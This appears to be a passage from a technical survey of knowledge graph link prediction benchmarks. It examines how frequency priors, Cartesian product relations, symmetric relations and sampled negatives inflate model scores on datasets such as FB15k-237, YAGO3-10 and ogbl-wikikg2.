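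The predictor got this result without using any information about the destination. Only the filter used the head, to look up the months already recorded for it. An embedding model needs only to score months above everything else for this relation, because the filter then removes every month except the correct one. The reverse query, (?, month, July), is just as easy, because every destination has July as a tail and the filter removes all of them except the one in the test triple.

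These relations come from how researchers extracted the dataset. Freebase stored facts with more than two parts in intermediate nodes, such as a node for the climate of one place in one month. The extraction turned each path through such a node into a direct link between two entities. In the climate example, it kept the link from the place to the month but dropped the climate data that made the link informative, so a model that completes the link correctly has predicted only that the place has a given month, such as July.

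Fixed sets could account for much of the baseline's score. If the baseline ranked the right answer first in all of these queries, they would contribute 0.127 of its 0.236, and its MRR on the remaining queries would be about 0.125, close to its score on CoDEx-M. If RESCAL did the same, its MRR on the remaining queries would be about 0.262. The 0.127 is an upper bound because filtering sometimes leaves several candidates, but fixed sets may still explain a large part of the difference between the two datasets. They inflate the scores of both predictors, so removing them would lower both scores but not necessarily narrow the gap between them.

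Safavi and Koutra conclude that CoDEx-M is the more suitable test for link prediction. They built CoDEx-M, so they had an interest in the comparison, but anyone with the two datasets can recompute the counts. The baseline still scores 0.135 on CoDEx-M, so frequencies help to some extent there too.

### A trained model that ignores the head

Counting gives no information about an entity that has never been a tail of the relation in question, a weakness that a trained model can avoid. The RE model of Douglas and colleagues, which scores tails without using the head, has one vector for each entity as a tail. Because this vector has to fit all the relations in which the entity is a tail, RE can learn that a common birthplace is also a plausible place of death. Its score therefore reflects more than P(t|r).

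Douglas and colleagues trained RE and several standard models on five graphs and ranked each right answer against 500 randomly drawn wrong ones. The table compares RE with RotatE and with PairRE, which gives each relation one vector to multiply the head's vector and another to multiply the tail's. WN11 and WN18 are subsets of WordNet. For the last column, Douglas and colleagues drew half of the wrong answers from P(t|r), which makes those answers much more plausible.

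| Graph | RE | RotatE | PairRE | RE with more plausible wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN11 | 0.127 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.028 |
| WN18 | 0.104 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.027 |
| FB15k | 0.253 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.142 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.298 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.179 |
| ogbl-wikikg2 | 0.423 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.133 |

RE does worst on the two WordNet graphs, which have fewer than 20 relations each. Douglas and colleagues suggest that graphs with more relations favour this kind of learning. A plausible reason is that a specific relation, such as the currency of a film's budget, narrows down the answer much more than a general one, such as "is a kind of". But with only five graphs, it is hard to separate the effect of the number of relations from the effects of WordNet's other differences from the rest.

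The cleaned version of FB15k is a harder test than the original, but RE, which ignores the head, comes closer to the full models on it. Removing inverse and near-duplicate relations lowered RotatE's MRR from 0.68 to 0.50, because the model could no longer look up the answer in a reversed or duplicate fact. RE could never use those facts, and its MRR rose slightly, from 37% of RotatE's to 60% (calculated from the two Freebase rows of the table).

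On ogbl-wikikg2, RE scores almost as high as RotatE. The 500 wrong answers are drawn from 2.5 million entities, so few are of the right type, and a model can usually rank the correct answer above them by recognising its type. PairRE still scores clearly higher than RE. Ranking by P(t|r) alone gave a tail MRR of only 0.23, which suggests that generalising to unseen tails helps RE on a graph of this size, although RE's figure also includes head queries.

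These scores can't be compared with the CoDEx results, which rank the right answer against every entity instead of a sample of 500. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities, so each wrong answer has about a 3.4% chance of being in the sample. If 29 wrong answers rank above the right one in the full ranking, about one of them would be in the sample, and the right answer's rank would improve from 30 to about 2. RE's score of 0.298 on FB15k-237 therefore doesn't show that it is better than the CoDEx baseline, which scored 0.236.

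### Newer systems

Most of the best scores on FB15k-237 now come from other kinds of system. Graph neural networks compute an entity's vector from its neighbours in the graph. One of them, AdaProp (2023), passes information outward from the entity in the query. Knowledge graph foundation models learn no vectors for particular entities or relations, so they can work on graphs they were not trained on. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (Huang, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on a graph with the relations "provide" and "research" that then has to predict links in a graph with "supply" and "produce". The model can do this because the new relations have similar positions in the network to the old ones. A third group of systems uses large language models to choose among candidate answers.

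Foundation models and language models can still rely on frequencies. A foundation model has no stored vector for the dollar, but it reads the training graph when it answers, where the dollar has more than a thousand links from film budgets. There is some direct evidence that language models rely on frequencies. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that the accuracy of a language model fine-tuned on a materials science graph rose steadily with the answer's frequency, while the subject's frequency had no discernible effect.

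Tests of these systems against a frequency baseline seem to be rare, and there may be none on FB15k-237. The closest recent comparison is probably in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026), which uses relational databases instead of standard knowledge graphs. Pradel treated each row as an entity and each column that points to another table as a relation. The models had to predict which row a hidden cell pointed to, for instance which driver a race result belonged to. They received no text or numbers from the tables and had no training on these databases. One control was a heuristic based on degree.

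ULTRA, a foundation model pretrained on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-M, beat the degree heuristic on at most one of 13 such columns in a Formula 1 database and on none of 11 in a database of forum posts. The same version had a respectable mean MRR of 0.373 over 40 knowledge graph benchmarks in Pradel's own tests, but that performance didn't carry over to these databases. A version pretrained on more graphs beat both the heuristic and an untrained network on five columns in each database. Pradel's own model, pretrained on the same three graphs as the first ULTRA, placed the right row in the top ten for 78% to 100% of queries on the four columns for drivers and constructors, well above the heuristic. It stayed near chance where the targets were hard to tell apart, such as individual races.

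These results show that a degree heuristic can compete with a modern system, but some models clearly beat it. The results are weak evidence about FB15k-237, because the databases were unfamiliar to the models and lacked most of their content. Degree is also a cruder guide than P(t|r), because it doesn't depend on the relation.

Without a direct test, the best available option is to compare the baseline's 0.236 with published scores. The scores for foundation models below come from *Flock* (2025), which introduced a model of the same name based on random walks through the graph and compared it with ULTRA and a successor, TRIX. The scores for AdaProp and the language models come from *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a system called CoSC and took the other scores from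 earlier papers.

| System | Type | MRR on FB15k-237 | Lead over 0.236 | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RESCAL | Embedding model | 0.356 | 0.120 | Same test as the baseline |
| Flock | Foundation model | 0.343 | 0.107 | Filtered ranking, fine-tuned |
| TRIX | Foundation model | 0.366 | 0.130 | Filtered ranking, fine-tuned |
| ULTRA | Foundation model | 0.368 | 0.132 | Filtered ranking, fine-tuned |
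| AdaProp | Graph neural network | 0.417 | 0.181 | Score from an earlier paper |
| SSQR | Language model | 0.459 | 0.223 | Score from an earlier paper |
| ReaLM | Language model | 0.467 | 0.231 | Score from an earlier paper |
| CoSC | Language model | 0.502 | Not comparable | Re-ranks 20 candidates, counts queries differently |

On FB15k-237, the fine-tuned foundation models lead the baseline by about as much as RESCAL did in 2020, even though their pretraining data included that graph. On CoDEx-M, where frequencies are less predictive, ULTRA's MRR is 0.372, TRIX's is 0.365 and Flock's is 0.351. ULTRA's lead over the 2020 ComplEx model there is 0.035, compared with a lead of only 0.012 over RESCAL on FB15k-237. This fits the idea that better models have less room to show an advantage on a test set with a strong prior, although two datasets can't establish it.

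CoSC's score is the hardest to compare with the frequency baseline. The system takes 20 candidates from AdaProp and reorders them. Wang and colleagues evaluated it on 22,850 queries, but the 20,466 test triples of FB15k-237 give 40,932 queries when the head and tail of each triple are hidden in turn. They also count a query as covered if the 20 candidates include at least one of its right answers. Both details suggest that they merged queries that differ only in their right answer, which would change the weight of each answer in the average. A comparison would require rerunning the frequency baseline under the same rules.

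One component of CoSC is close to a frequency baseline. For each query, it finds the 50 other heads that share the most facts with the query's head. It then scores each candidate by how many of those heads have it as a tail of the relation, giving more weight to heads that share more facts. If the component used all heads and weighted them equally, the score would be the tail-relation count. For a film with Japanese actors and a Japanese production company, the similar films may mostly have budgets in yen, and the component would then favour the yen even though the dollar is far more common overall.

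A predictor of this kind would be a useful second baseline because it would show how accurate simple counting can be when it takes the head into account. Wang and colleagues don't report CoSC's accuracy without the component, so its contribution is unknown. The language models' pretraining data may also have included text about the entities, so a lead over the baseline isn't necessarily due to the graph.

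### Comparing query by query

A model whose average is close to the baseline's may be answering different queries correctly. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the baseline's first guess is right 200 times and the model's is right 260 times. With these totals, the number of queries that both get right could be anywhere between the two extremes in the table.

| Whose first guess is right | Largest possible overlap | Smallest possible overlap |
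| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 200 | 0 |
| Only the baseline | 0 | 200 |
| Only the model | 60 | 260 |
| Neither | 740 | 540 |

If the overlap is as large as possible, the model finds every answer that counting finds and 60 more. If it is as small as possible, the model finds 260 answers that counting misses and fails on every query that counting gets right. A model that relied heavily on the prior would have close to the largest overlap, but the averages alone don't show how large the overlap is. For the same reason, a baseline MRR that is 66% of RESCAL's doesn't mean that 66% of RESCAL's score comes from frequencies. The results per relation narrow the range of possible overlap, but even on a relation where RESCAL shows no gain, the two predictors could succeed on different heads.

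Two trained models can also differ in this way. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) compares TuckER with pLogicNet, which combines embeddings with logical rules, on FB15k-237. For the most popular group of facts, TuckER ranked the right answer second and pLogicNet ranked it fifth. pLogicNet did substantially better on less common combinations of entity and relation, such as the films shot by the cinematographer Tak Fujimoto. Popularity in this second comparison refers to the entity and relation in the query, not to the answer, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't test whether the models rely on P(t|r).

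The comparison only requires saving the rank each predictor gives to each right answer. Agreement on a common answer is weak evidence, as the film budgets showed. Queries whose right answer is not the relation's most common tail are more informative, and so are the model's mistakes on them. If its wrong first guess is usually the most common tail, it is probably following the prior. If its wrong guesses vary with the head, it is using some information about the head, even if badly.

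## Removing the test questions that a default answer solves

An average doesn't show which queries a model answers by default. One way to find out is to identify in advance the test queries that a default answer would solve, remove them and score the models again. Rossi and colleagues did this with nine models in their 2021 bias study. On FB15k-237, every model's Hits@1 fell, in most cases by a quarter to a third. How strongly this drop suggests that the models ignore the head depends on which queries they removed and how hard the remaining ones are.

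### Why the test sets are skewed

FB15k, from which FB15k-237 was derived, contains only well-documented entities. According to Akrami and colleagues, an entity had to appear at least 100 times in Freebase and have a link to Wikipedia, and a relation needed at least 100 facts. Rossi and Matinata (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, say instead that the dataset was built from every fact about the 100 most mentioned entities. The threshold of 100 appearances fits the dataset better. Rossi and Matinata removed the 100 entities with the highest degree from FB15k and still had a graph to train and test on. If every fact had involved one of those entities, almost nothing would have been left.

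A threshold like this can make a relation's answers more uneven. FB15k excludes any currency with fewer than 100 appearances in Freebase, along with every film budget in that currency, so the dollar's share of the remaining budgets rises. Some of the skew must already be in Freebase, though, and these papers don't measure how much the selection adds.

Rossi and Matinata report that less than 15% of the entities in the datasets they examined cover more than 80% of the facts. The United States appears in about 2% of FB15k's facts, roughly 150 times the average for an entity (calculated from the number of entities).

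The test set is about as skewed as the training set because the builders split the facts at random. If dollars were as common in the test set's film budgets as in the training set's, 145 of the 151 test facts would be in dollars, and the actual number is 146.

Since every query counts equally, a small part of the graph accounts for most of the score. On FB15k, Rossi and Matinata found that 24.1% of the entities supply 80% of TransE's top-ten hits, and 28.5% supply 80% of DistMult's. On WN18 the figures are 9.87% and 11.6%. A model that was equally accurate for every entity would also get most of its hits from the entities with the most queries, so this concentration isn't in itself evidence of a fault in the models.

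In two further experiments, Rossi and Matinata found that the effect of removing the highest-degree entities depended on whether they also removed them from training. When they only skipped the test predictions for these entities and left the models as trained, Hits@10 on FB15k fell as they skipped more entities. They then deleted the top entities from both the training and the test set and retrained TransE. Hits@10 rose from 75.67% on the full dataset to 76.55% without the top 10 entities, 78.22% without the top 25 and 80.64% without the top 100.

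This is probably partly because deleting an entity also deletes hard queries. Deleting the United States removes the easy query (Barack Obama, nationality, ?), but also (?, nationality, United States), where the model must pick one American out of thousands. Rossi and Matinata give this explanation and add that the model may have overfitted to the high-degree entities. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

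In *Tracing the Impact of Bias in Link Prediction*, Russo, Sawischa and Vidal (2024) looked for such imbalances in seven datasets, including FB15k-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10. They wrote their measures in SPARQL, a standard query language for graph data, so that others can apply them to new graphs. They found over-represented entities and relations, as well as redundant information, in all seven datasets. They report that these raise the scores of TransE, the only model they tested.

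### Relations in which every pair is true

The relations with a fixed set of answers, such as the one between travel destinations and months, are an extreme case. Akrami and colleagues call them Cartesian product relations, because every head goes with every tail. They detect them by comparing the number of recorded triples with the number of possible pairs:

density = (triples with relation r) / (heads of r × tails of r)

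A relation counts as a Cartesian product if its density exceeds 0.8. With 50 destinations and 12 months, there are 600 possible pairs, so 540 recorded triples would give a density of 0.9.

By this test, 142 of FB15k's 1,345 relations are Cartesian products. The proportion is almost the same in the version of Freebase from which FB15k probably came (2,951 of 28,203), so FB15k's builders did not create the problem by choosing unusual relations. But Cartesian products contain about 2.2% of FB15k's facts and only 0.7% of Freebase's (calculated from the published counts). One likely reason for the difference is that 67% of FB15k's facts are direct links that bypass Freebase's intermediate nodes, compared with about 15% in Freebase.

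Models do very well on these relations. On FB15k, ConvE has an MRR of 0.881 on the Cartesian product relations in the test set, compared with 0.444 on the relations that are neither Cartesian products nor reversed or duplicate versions of others. On FB15k-237, TransE, ConvE and RotatE all reach 0.98 on the relation between destinations and months, as expected if filtering usually leaves only the right month.

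Akrami and colleagues also tried a rule that treats every possible pair as true. On nine such relations from FB15k, it put the right answer in the top ten 98.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for TransE. The rule's MRR was higher than TransE's on five of the nine relations, lower on three and equal on one. On the relation linking schools to the sexes they accept, the rule's MRR was 0.88 and TransE's was 0.10.

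The rule's apparent errors also included correct answers that are missing from FB15k, so a low score can partly reflect gaps in the benchmark. On the relation between dietary restrictions and compatible ingredients, the rule's MRR was 0.43 when Akrami and colleagues filtered out only the other correct answers in FB15k, and 0.60 when they filtered out all those in Freebase.

### Three criteria for an easy query

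Rossi and colleagues defined three types of bias that can make a test prediction artificially easy, and counted the predictions prone to each:

| Type | A tail prediction (h, r, t) is bias-prone if | Their example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | t is the tail in more than 75% of the relation's training triples | Barack Obama's gender, if most people in the graph are male |
| 2 | the relation allows several tails per head, and more than 50% of its heads have t as one of them | English as a language of Cristiano Ronaldo, if most people in the graph speak it |
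| 3 | another relation s links h to t in training, and r also links more than 50% of the pairs that s links | The producer of a TV programme, if the creator is usually the producer too |

Type 1 is the frequency prior with a cut-off, P(t|r) > 0.75. Type 2 is closely related to it. A head and a tail occur together at most once under a given relation, so the number of triples with tail t is also the number of heads that have t. It follows that

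share of heads with t = P(t|r) × average number of tails per head

If people in the graph speak two languages on average, English meets the criterion for Type 2 when it accounts for more than 25% of the triples. In the relation between destinations and months, each month has a prior of only 1/12, but if the training set has ten months per destination on average, each month belongs to 83% of the destinations and meets the criterion. At most one tail per relation can meet the criterion for Type 1, while all of them can meet the criterion for Type 2.

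Type 3 covers overlaps between relations, such as the near-duplicate relations in YAGO3-10. These overlaps depend on the head entity, so only Types 1 and 2 are relevant to the frequency prior.

| Test set | Test predictions | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Any type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k | 118,142 | 2.5% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| FB15k-237 | 40,932 | 4.4% | 5.5% | 0% | 9.8% |
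| YAGO3-10 | 10,000 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| WN18 | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WN18RR | 6,268 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper contains two errors. In the text, Rossi and colleagues give the total for FB15k as 26.7%, but their counts support the 21.3% in their table. The table also lists 36,482 predictions in FB15k-237 after removing Type 2, which can't be right, because 36,912 are left after removing all three types. The correct number is probably about 38,682, based on the 5.5% printed beside the count. With that correction, 1,787 predictions are of Type 1, about 2,250 are of Type 2 and 4,020 are of either, so the two types overlap in about 17 cases.

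The thresholds are a choice, and they are strict. A tail that accounts for 70% of a relation's triples doesn't meet the Type 1 criterion, although guessing it would usually be right. Safavi and Koutra found that queries on relations with a fixed set of answers make up 12.7% of FB15k-237. That is more than the 9.8% for all types here, so the criteria must miss some of those queries too.

A frequency prior still helps on the remaining queries. Even if Safavi and Koutra's frequency baseline answered every bias-prone query perfectly, those queries would contribute only 0.098 of its overall MRR of 0.236. Its MRR on the remaining queries must therefore be at least 0.153 (calculated from the two papers).

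### Scoring the models again

Rossi and colleagues recalculated the scores of 19 models from the published results of the 2020 comparison, leaving out the bias-prone predictions. They did not change the training sets or retrain the models. The paper gives the results for nine models, including AnyBURL, which uses logical rules instead of embeddings.

The change in the average also reveals how accurate each model was on the removed queries. In FB15k-237, these are 4,020 of 40,932, or 9.82%. The overall Hits@1 is a weighted average of the two groups:

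Hits@1 overall = 0.0982 × Hits@1 on the removed queries + 0.9018 × Hits@1 on the rest

For ComplEx, the published values are 0.272 overall and 0.205 on the questions that remain. The accuracy on the removed questions is therefore (0.272 − 0.9018 × 0.205) / 0.0982, or about 89%. The last two columns below come from this calculation and are not in the paper. Rounding in the published scores could move the calculated accuracies by about one percentage point.

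| Model | Hits@1, all queries | Hits@1 without bias-prone queries | Relative drop | Accuracy on the removed queries | Share of all hits from the removed queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ComplEx | 0.272 | 0.205 | 24.6% | 89% | 32% |
| AnyBURL | 0.269 | 0.201 | 25.5% | 89% | 33% |
| InteractE | 0.263 | 0.197 | 25.3% | 87% | 32% |
| TuckER | 0.259 | 0.191 | 26.3% | 88% | 33% |
| HAKE | 0.249 | 0.189 | 24.2% | 80% | 32% |
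| TransE | 0.217 | 0.153 | 29.6% | 80% | 36% |
| CrossE | 0.212 | 0.145 | 31.7% | 83% | 38% |
| RSN | 0.198 | 0.130 | 34.6% | 82% | 41% |
| CapsE | 0.073 | 0.028 | 62.1% | 49% | 65% |

Under a tenth of the queries thus supply about a third of the hits for most of these models. ComplEx answers about 11,130 queries correctly on its first guess, and about 3,570 of those queries are bias-prone. By the same calculation, its accuracy is about 99% on Type 1 queries and 80% on Type 2. A frequency baseline would get every Type 1 query right, since the answer is by definition the relation's most common tail.

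CapsE comes closest to predicting only default answers. It gets about 80% of the Type 1 queries right but only 3% of the queries that meet none of the criteria. However, its Hits@1 is 0.019 on FB15k and zero on YAGO3-10, so these results may reflect a failed model or an unfavourable way of counting ties more than a property of embeddings in general.

MRR falls less than Hits@1 because a model still gets some credit for ranking the right answer second or third. On FB15k-237, ComplEx's MRR falls from 0.367 to 0.306 and TransE's from 0.310 to 0.249. The frequency baseline's MRR on the remaining queries is at least 0.153, which is at least half of ComplEx's.

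The drops on YAGO3-10 are much larger, but frequencies explain little of them. ComplEx's Hits@1 falls from 0.501 to 0.186 when Rossi and colleagues remove all three types. Removing only Type 3 reduces it to 0.232, but removing only Type 1 leaves it at 0.487. The main cause is the near-duplicate pair of relations between athletes and teams.

Those duplicates partly hide the effect of default answers on YAGO3-10. Removing Type 3 leaves 4,876 predictions, of which 283 are Type 1 or 2. These 283 account for about a quarter of ComplEx's hits on the remaining predictions and about 42% of TransE's (calculated from the published scores).

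On FB15k, more than a fifth of the predictions are bias-prone, yet removing them lowers ComplEx's Hits@1 only from 0.823 to 0.788. Rossi and colleagues attribute this apparent robustness to inverse relations, which make many of the remaining queries easy too. The size of the drop therefore depends on which queries remain, and a small drop doesn't prove that a model doesn't rely on default answers.

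### Easy questions or ignored heads

Rossi and colleagues conclude that the models have learned these biases. That is plausible, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't establish it, because the remaining queries could be harder for any method. Removing easy questions from an exam lowers the average mark of students who understand the subject as well as that of students who guess.

AnyBURL's Hits@1 falls by 25.5%, almost the same drop as ComplEx's. Rossi and colleagues infer that the problem lies in the data and not in a particular way of learning from it. But we would also expect similar drops if AnyBURL and ComplEx both used the head but found questions with few plausible answers easier.

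There is good evidence that many of the remaining queries are harder. Akrami and colleagues split the FB15k-237 results by how many heads and tails a relation allows. For relations in which many heads share one tail, such as a film's budget currency, TuckER ranked the right tail in the top ten 87.84% of the time but the right head only 21.52%. Removing an easy query such as (film A, budget currency, ?) leaves its much harder counterpart, (?, budget currency, US dollar), in the test set.

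The criteria also select queries by their right answer, which makes the model look worse on the rest of the relation. A query about the currency of a film's budget counts as bias-prone if the answer is dollars but not if it is yen, so removing the bias-prone queries leaves only films for which the default is wrong. A user of the model doesn't know in advance which kind of film they are asking about. Removing all queries on a skewed relation, whatever the answer, would avoid this distortion.

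For Type 1, the distortion is small on FB15k-237. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, at most about 600 answers from these relations remain, a third of the 1,787 removed. Removing them too would raise ComplEx's Hits@1 on the remaining queries from 0.205 to at most 0.208. Type 2 could have a larger effect, but a similar limit can't be calculated from the published counts.

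A comparison within one relation is more informative, because it holds the kind of question and the set of possible answers fixed. If a model gets the common answer right every time and the rare answers wrong every time, as with the film budgets, differences in difficulty between relations can't explain the result. But this pattern doesn't prove that the model ignored the head, since the evidence about the head may have been too weak to outweigh the prior.

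The invented relation from the discussion of training, with tail A at 80% and B, C, D and E at 5% each, can illustrate the problem. Suppose that each head carries a clue that points to the right tail 70% of the time and otherwise to one of the other four at random. If the clue points to B, A still has a probability of 56% and B has 33%, so a predictor that combines the clue with the prior always guesses A. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the best guess is always the tail it points to. For 100 test queries, the expected results are:

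| Predictor | Right on the 80 queries with answer A | Right on the 20 other queries | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prior alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The 70% clue alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| The 70% clue and the prior | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The 90% clue and the prior | 72 | 18 | 90 |

The predictor makes the same first guesses whether it uses the prior alone or combines it with the weaker clue, but the lower ranks differ. When the clue correctly points to a rare tail, the combined predictor ranks that tail second, behind A. Its MRR on the 20 rare queries is 0.43, compared with 0.29 for the prior alone, which leaves the four rare tails tied. A within-relation test should therefore measure where the rare answers rank as well as whether they come first.

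Rossi and colleagues report such a contrast only for film budgets, where just five test facts have an answer other than the default. They published their code and data, so the same comparison should be possible for other skewed relations in FB15k-237. Pooling those relations would give a much larger sample.

Re-scoring also can't show what the models would have learned without the shortcut, because training had already rewarded them for using it. Akrami and colleagues tested this for overlapping relations by removing the duplicates from YAGO3-10 and retraining the models. TransE's MRR fell from 0.504 on the original dataset to 0.190 on the cleaned version, and RotatE's fell from 0.499 to 0.214, so the models did not learn other patterns that made up for the loss. But the duplicates gave away links between particular entities rather than a default answer, so this is only indirect evidence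 about the prior.

### WordNet and symmetric relations

No prediction in either WordNet test set meets the criteria. Rossi and colleagues think this may be because WordNet is a dictionary-like hierarchy of meanings. Russo and colleagues find that WN18RR is also biased, which is consistent with this result because their measures cover redundant and over-represented data more broadly.

WN18RR has a different shortcut because its clean-up left in symmetric relations, which are three of its eleven relations. Akrami and colleagues report that about a third of the test triples appear in reverse in the training set. On the three symmetric relations, a simple rule based on data statistics gets 97.85% of its first guesses right.

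When Rossi and colleagues removed the queries on symmetric relations, ComplEx's Hits@1 fell from 0.443 to 0.161, TuckER's from 0.429 to 0.141 and AnyBURL's from 0.458 to 0.184. If the removed queries are about a third of the total, they accounted for roughly three quarters of ComplEx's hits. On WN18, which also has inverse relations, removing the queries on both kinds of relation lowered ComplEx's Hits@1 from 0.944 to 0.215.

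TransE is an exception on WN18RR because its Hits@1 rose from 0.028 to 0.042, although its MRR fell from 0.206 to 0.110. Its scoring function may explain this. Fitting a symmetric relation requires **h** + **r** to be close to **t** and **t** + **r** to be close to **h**, which pushes **r** towards zero. The entity closest to **h** + **r** is then often the head itself, so the right answer tends to come second or lower.

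These results show that a simple pattern can account for most of the hits on a test set even when default answers solve none of its questions, but they are not evidence about the frequency prior.

### Whether the remaining facts can be predicted

The low scores on the remaining queries made Rossi and colleagues worry that some of these facts may be impossible to infer from the training set, even for a person. If most of them are, a low score can't be used to judge whether a model has learned to use the head, and removing the easy queries would leave a pointless test. Rossi and colleagues planned to ask human workers whether the facts could be inferred, and argued that if most could not, new datasets would have to replace the current ones.

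The construction of FB15k-237 gives some support to this worry, because it removed some of the facts that a person could have inferred most easily. Akrami and colleagues object that deleting every test triple whose two entities already had a link in training, as Toutanova and Chen did, can discard useful evidence. For example, many people die where they were born, so a place of birth is a fair clue to a place of death, even though the two relations mean different things. Rossi and Matinata similarly object that the cleaned dataset can't test whether a model has learned that a father's child has him as a father.

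However, higher scores than those of the 2021 models are possible. AnyBURL's logical rules get about 20% of the remaining facts right at the first guess, so at least that many are predictable to some degree. Different methods also do best on different relations. In Akrami and colleagues' experiments, TuckER had the best MRR, including ties, on 91 of the 224 relations in the FB15k-237 test set, RotatE on 55 and the rule-mining system AMIE on 49. A combination of methods could probably answer more queries than any one alone.

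Later systems have also improved on these scores. AdaProp, the graph neural network from 2023, has a published MRR of 0.417 on FB15k-237. Even if it answered every bias-prone query perfectly, its MRR on the rest would still be about 0.35, compared with 0.306 for ComplEx. If the two tests are comparable, some of the facts that ComplEx ranked low were predictable from the graph.

Another approach is to build a test set from facts that are known to be predictable. Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* that a random split is poorly suited to testing whether models learn patterns of inference, because it doesn't keep a conclusion together with the facts that support it. They start with a set of logical rules and put examples of both the premises and the conclusions in the training set. They then apply the rules to the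 training set to get the test facts, and choose negatives that discourage models from learning rules that don't follow from the original ones.

Missing evidence can't explain a wrong answer on such a benchmark, so a low score is much easier to interpret. However, the rules determine what there is to learn, so a model's score doesn't measure how many of the missing facts in Freebase or Wikidata are predictable. A default answer could also still score well on a rule whose conclusions mostly share one tail, unless the negatives prevent this.

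## Changing the wrong answers the model must beat

A test can also keep every query and change the wrong answers. Suppose a query asks for the currency of a film's budget. If the wrong answers are people and rivers, the model only has to rank currencies above other kinds of entity. It has to distinguish between currencies only when the wrong answers are currencies too.

The invented relation from the discussion of training shows how much this matters. It has five possible tails in a graph of 10,000 entities, with A at 80% and the other four at 5% each. If a test ranks the right answer against 500 random entities, each other possible tail has only about a 5% chance of being among them. The MRRs below are calculated from these assumptions.

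| What the predictor knows | Against all other entities | Against 500 random entities | Against the four other possible tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which five entities can be tails | 0.333 | 0.936 | 0.333 |
| The frequency prior | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.857 |
| The right tail for every head | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the wrong answers are random, a predictor that knows only the type of the answer scores almost as well as one that knows the answer. Plausible wrong answers restore the difference, because recognising the type no longer earns credit. But a dominant default answer keeps most of its value. The frequency prior scores no lower than it does in a full ranking, because A is still right 80% of the time.

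### Random candidates on ogbl-wikikg2

Ranking all 2.5 million entities in ogbl-wikikg2 is slow, so the benchmark ranks each right answer against 500 sampled entities. Douglas and colleagues worked out the consequences for the relation that lists the languages a person speaks or writes. Wikidata has about 250 entities that are languages, so a sample contains on average 250 × 500 / 2,500,000 = 0.05 of them. The right answer is therefore the only language among the candidates about 95% of the time. In those cases, a model that scores languages above all other entities ranks the right answer first, whether that language is common or rare.

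Other relations have the same problem. Only about 10% of the test items have any wrong answer of the right kind, which helps to explain how P(t|r) alone reaches a tail MRR of 0.23. The score is probably no higher because P(t|r) relies on counts and fails on answers that never occurred with the relation in training. If 90% of tail queries have no plausible wrong answer, the prior gets a perfect score on each of those whose correct answer did occur with the relation in training. At most about a third of all tail queries can then have such an answer, or the MRR would be above 0.23 (calculated from the two published figures).

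Sampling also hides much larger errors here than on FB15k-237, because each wrong answer has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sampled. The table shows the effect on four ranks.

| Rank among all entities | Reciprocal rank | Average number of sampled answers above it | Average reciprocal rank in the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 5,001 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.63 |
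| 50,001 | 0.00002 | 10 | 0.10 |

A model that ranks the right answer 5,001st gets more credit here than a full ranking would give it for second place.

In *Are We Wasting Time?*, Cornell, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) compared sampled with full rankings and found results up to 40 percentage points lower with full rankings. They attribute the difference to easy candidates, since most random entities have nothing to do with the query's relation. At the time, ogbl-wikikg2 still used 500 sampled heads and 500 sampled tails, though its rules may have changed since.

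Research on graphs with timestamped links has the same problem. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) notes that EdgeBank, a simple baseline, does well on these graphs when the negatives are random. It also cites TGB 2.0, a benchmark for such graphs, where results depend on whether the candidates are random entities, entities chosen to suit the link, or all entities.

### Drawing candidates from the prior

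Each sample in ogbl-wikikg2 would need more than 20 times as many candidates to include about one language. Douglas and colleagues suggest drawing half of the wrong answers from P(t|r) instead, which takes less computation, and they call the result the resampled MRR. They used the same mixture to test RE, their model that ignores the head.

| Model | MRR, random candidates | Resampled MRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
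| PairRE | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| ComplEx | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| DistMult | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| TransE | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| RotatE | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| RE | 0.42 | 0.13 |

With random candidates, three of the five full models are within 0.02 of RE. Resampling lowers every score by at least half but separates the models. PairRE scores twice as high as RE, and Douglas and colleagues consider it the only model that clearly beats RE. TransE has the same average as RE, but this doesn't prove that TransE ignores the head.

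The models' ranking also changes. Across the models and altered versions of the graph that Douglas and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two metrics was about 0.6 on ogbl-wikikg2, compared with about 0.9 on the smaller graphs. Researchers who use random candidates can therefore misjudge which model is better, as well as how good the models are.

Resampling can also make a test easier. On FB15k, TransE's MRR rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and RotatE's from 0.68 to 0.83. This may be because these models can find many of FB15k's answers in reversed facts, so plausible wrong answers don't lower their scores much, while having fewer random candidates raises them.

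As in training, P(t|r) also gives zero probability to any entity that hasn't appeared as a tail of the relation. For a relation such as marriage, that excludes most plausible wrong answers, because each person usually appears as a spouse only once. Cornell and colleagues address this by using an entity's other relations. Something that lives in a place is probably a person, and so could also be a parent. Their method records which positions each entity fills, as head or tail of each relation, and counts how often the same entity fills any two positions. It then scores every entity for every position.

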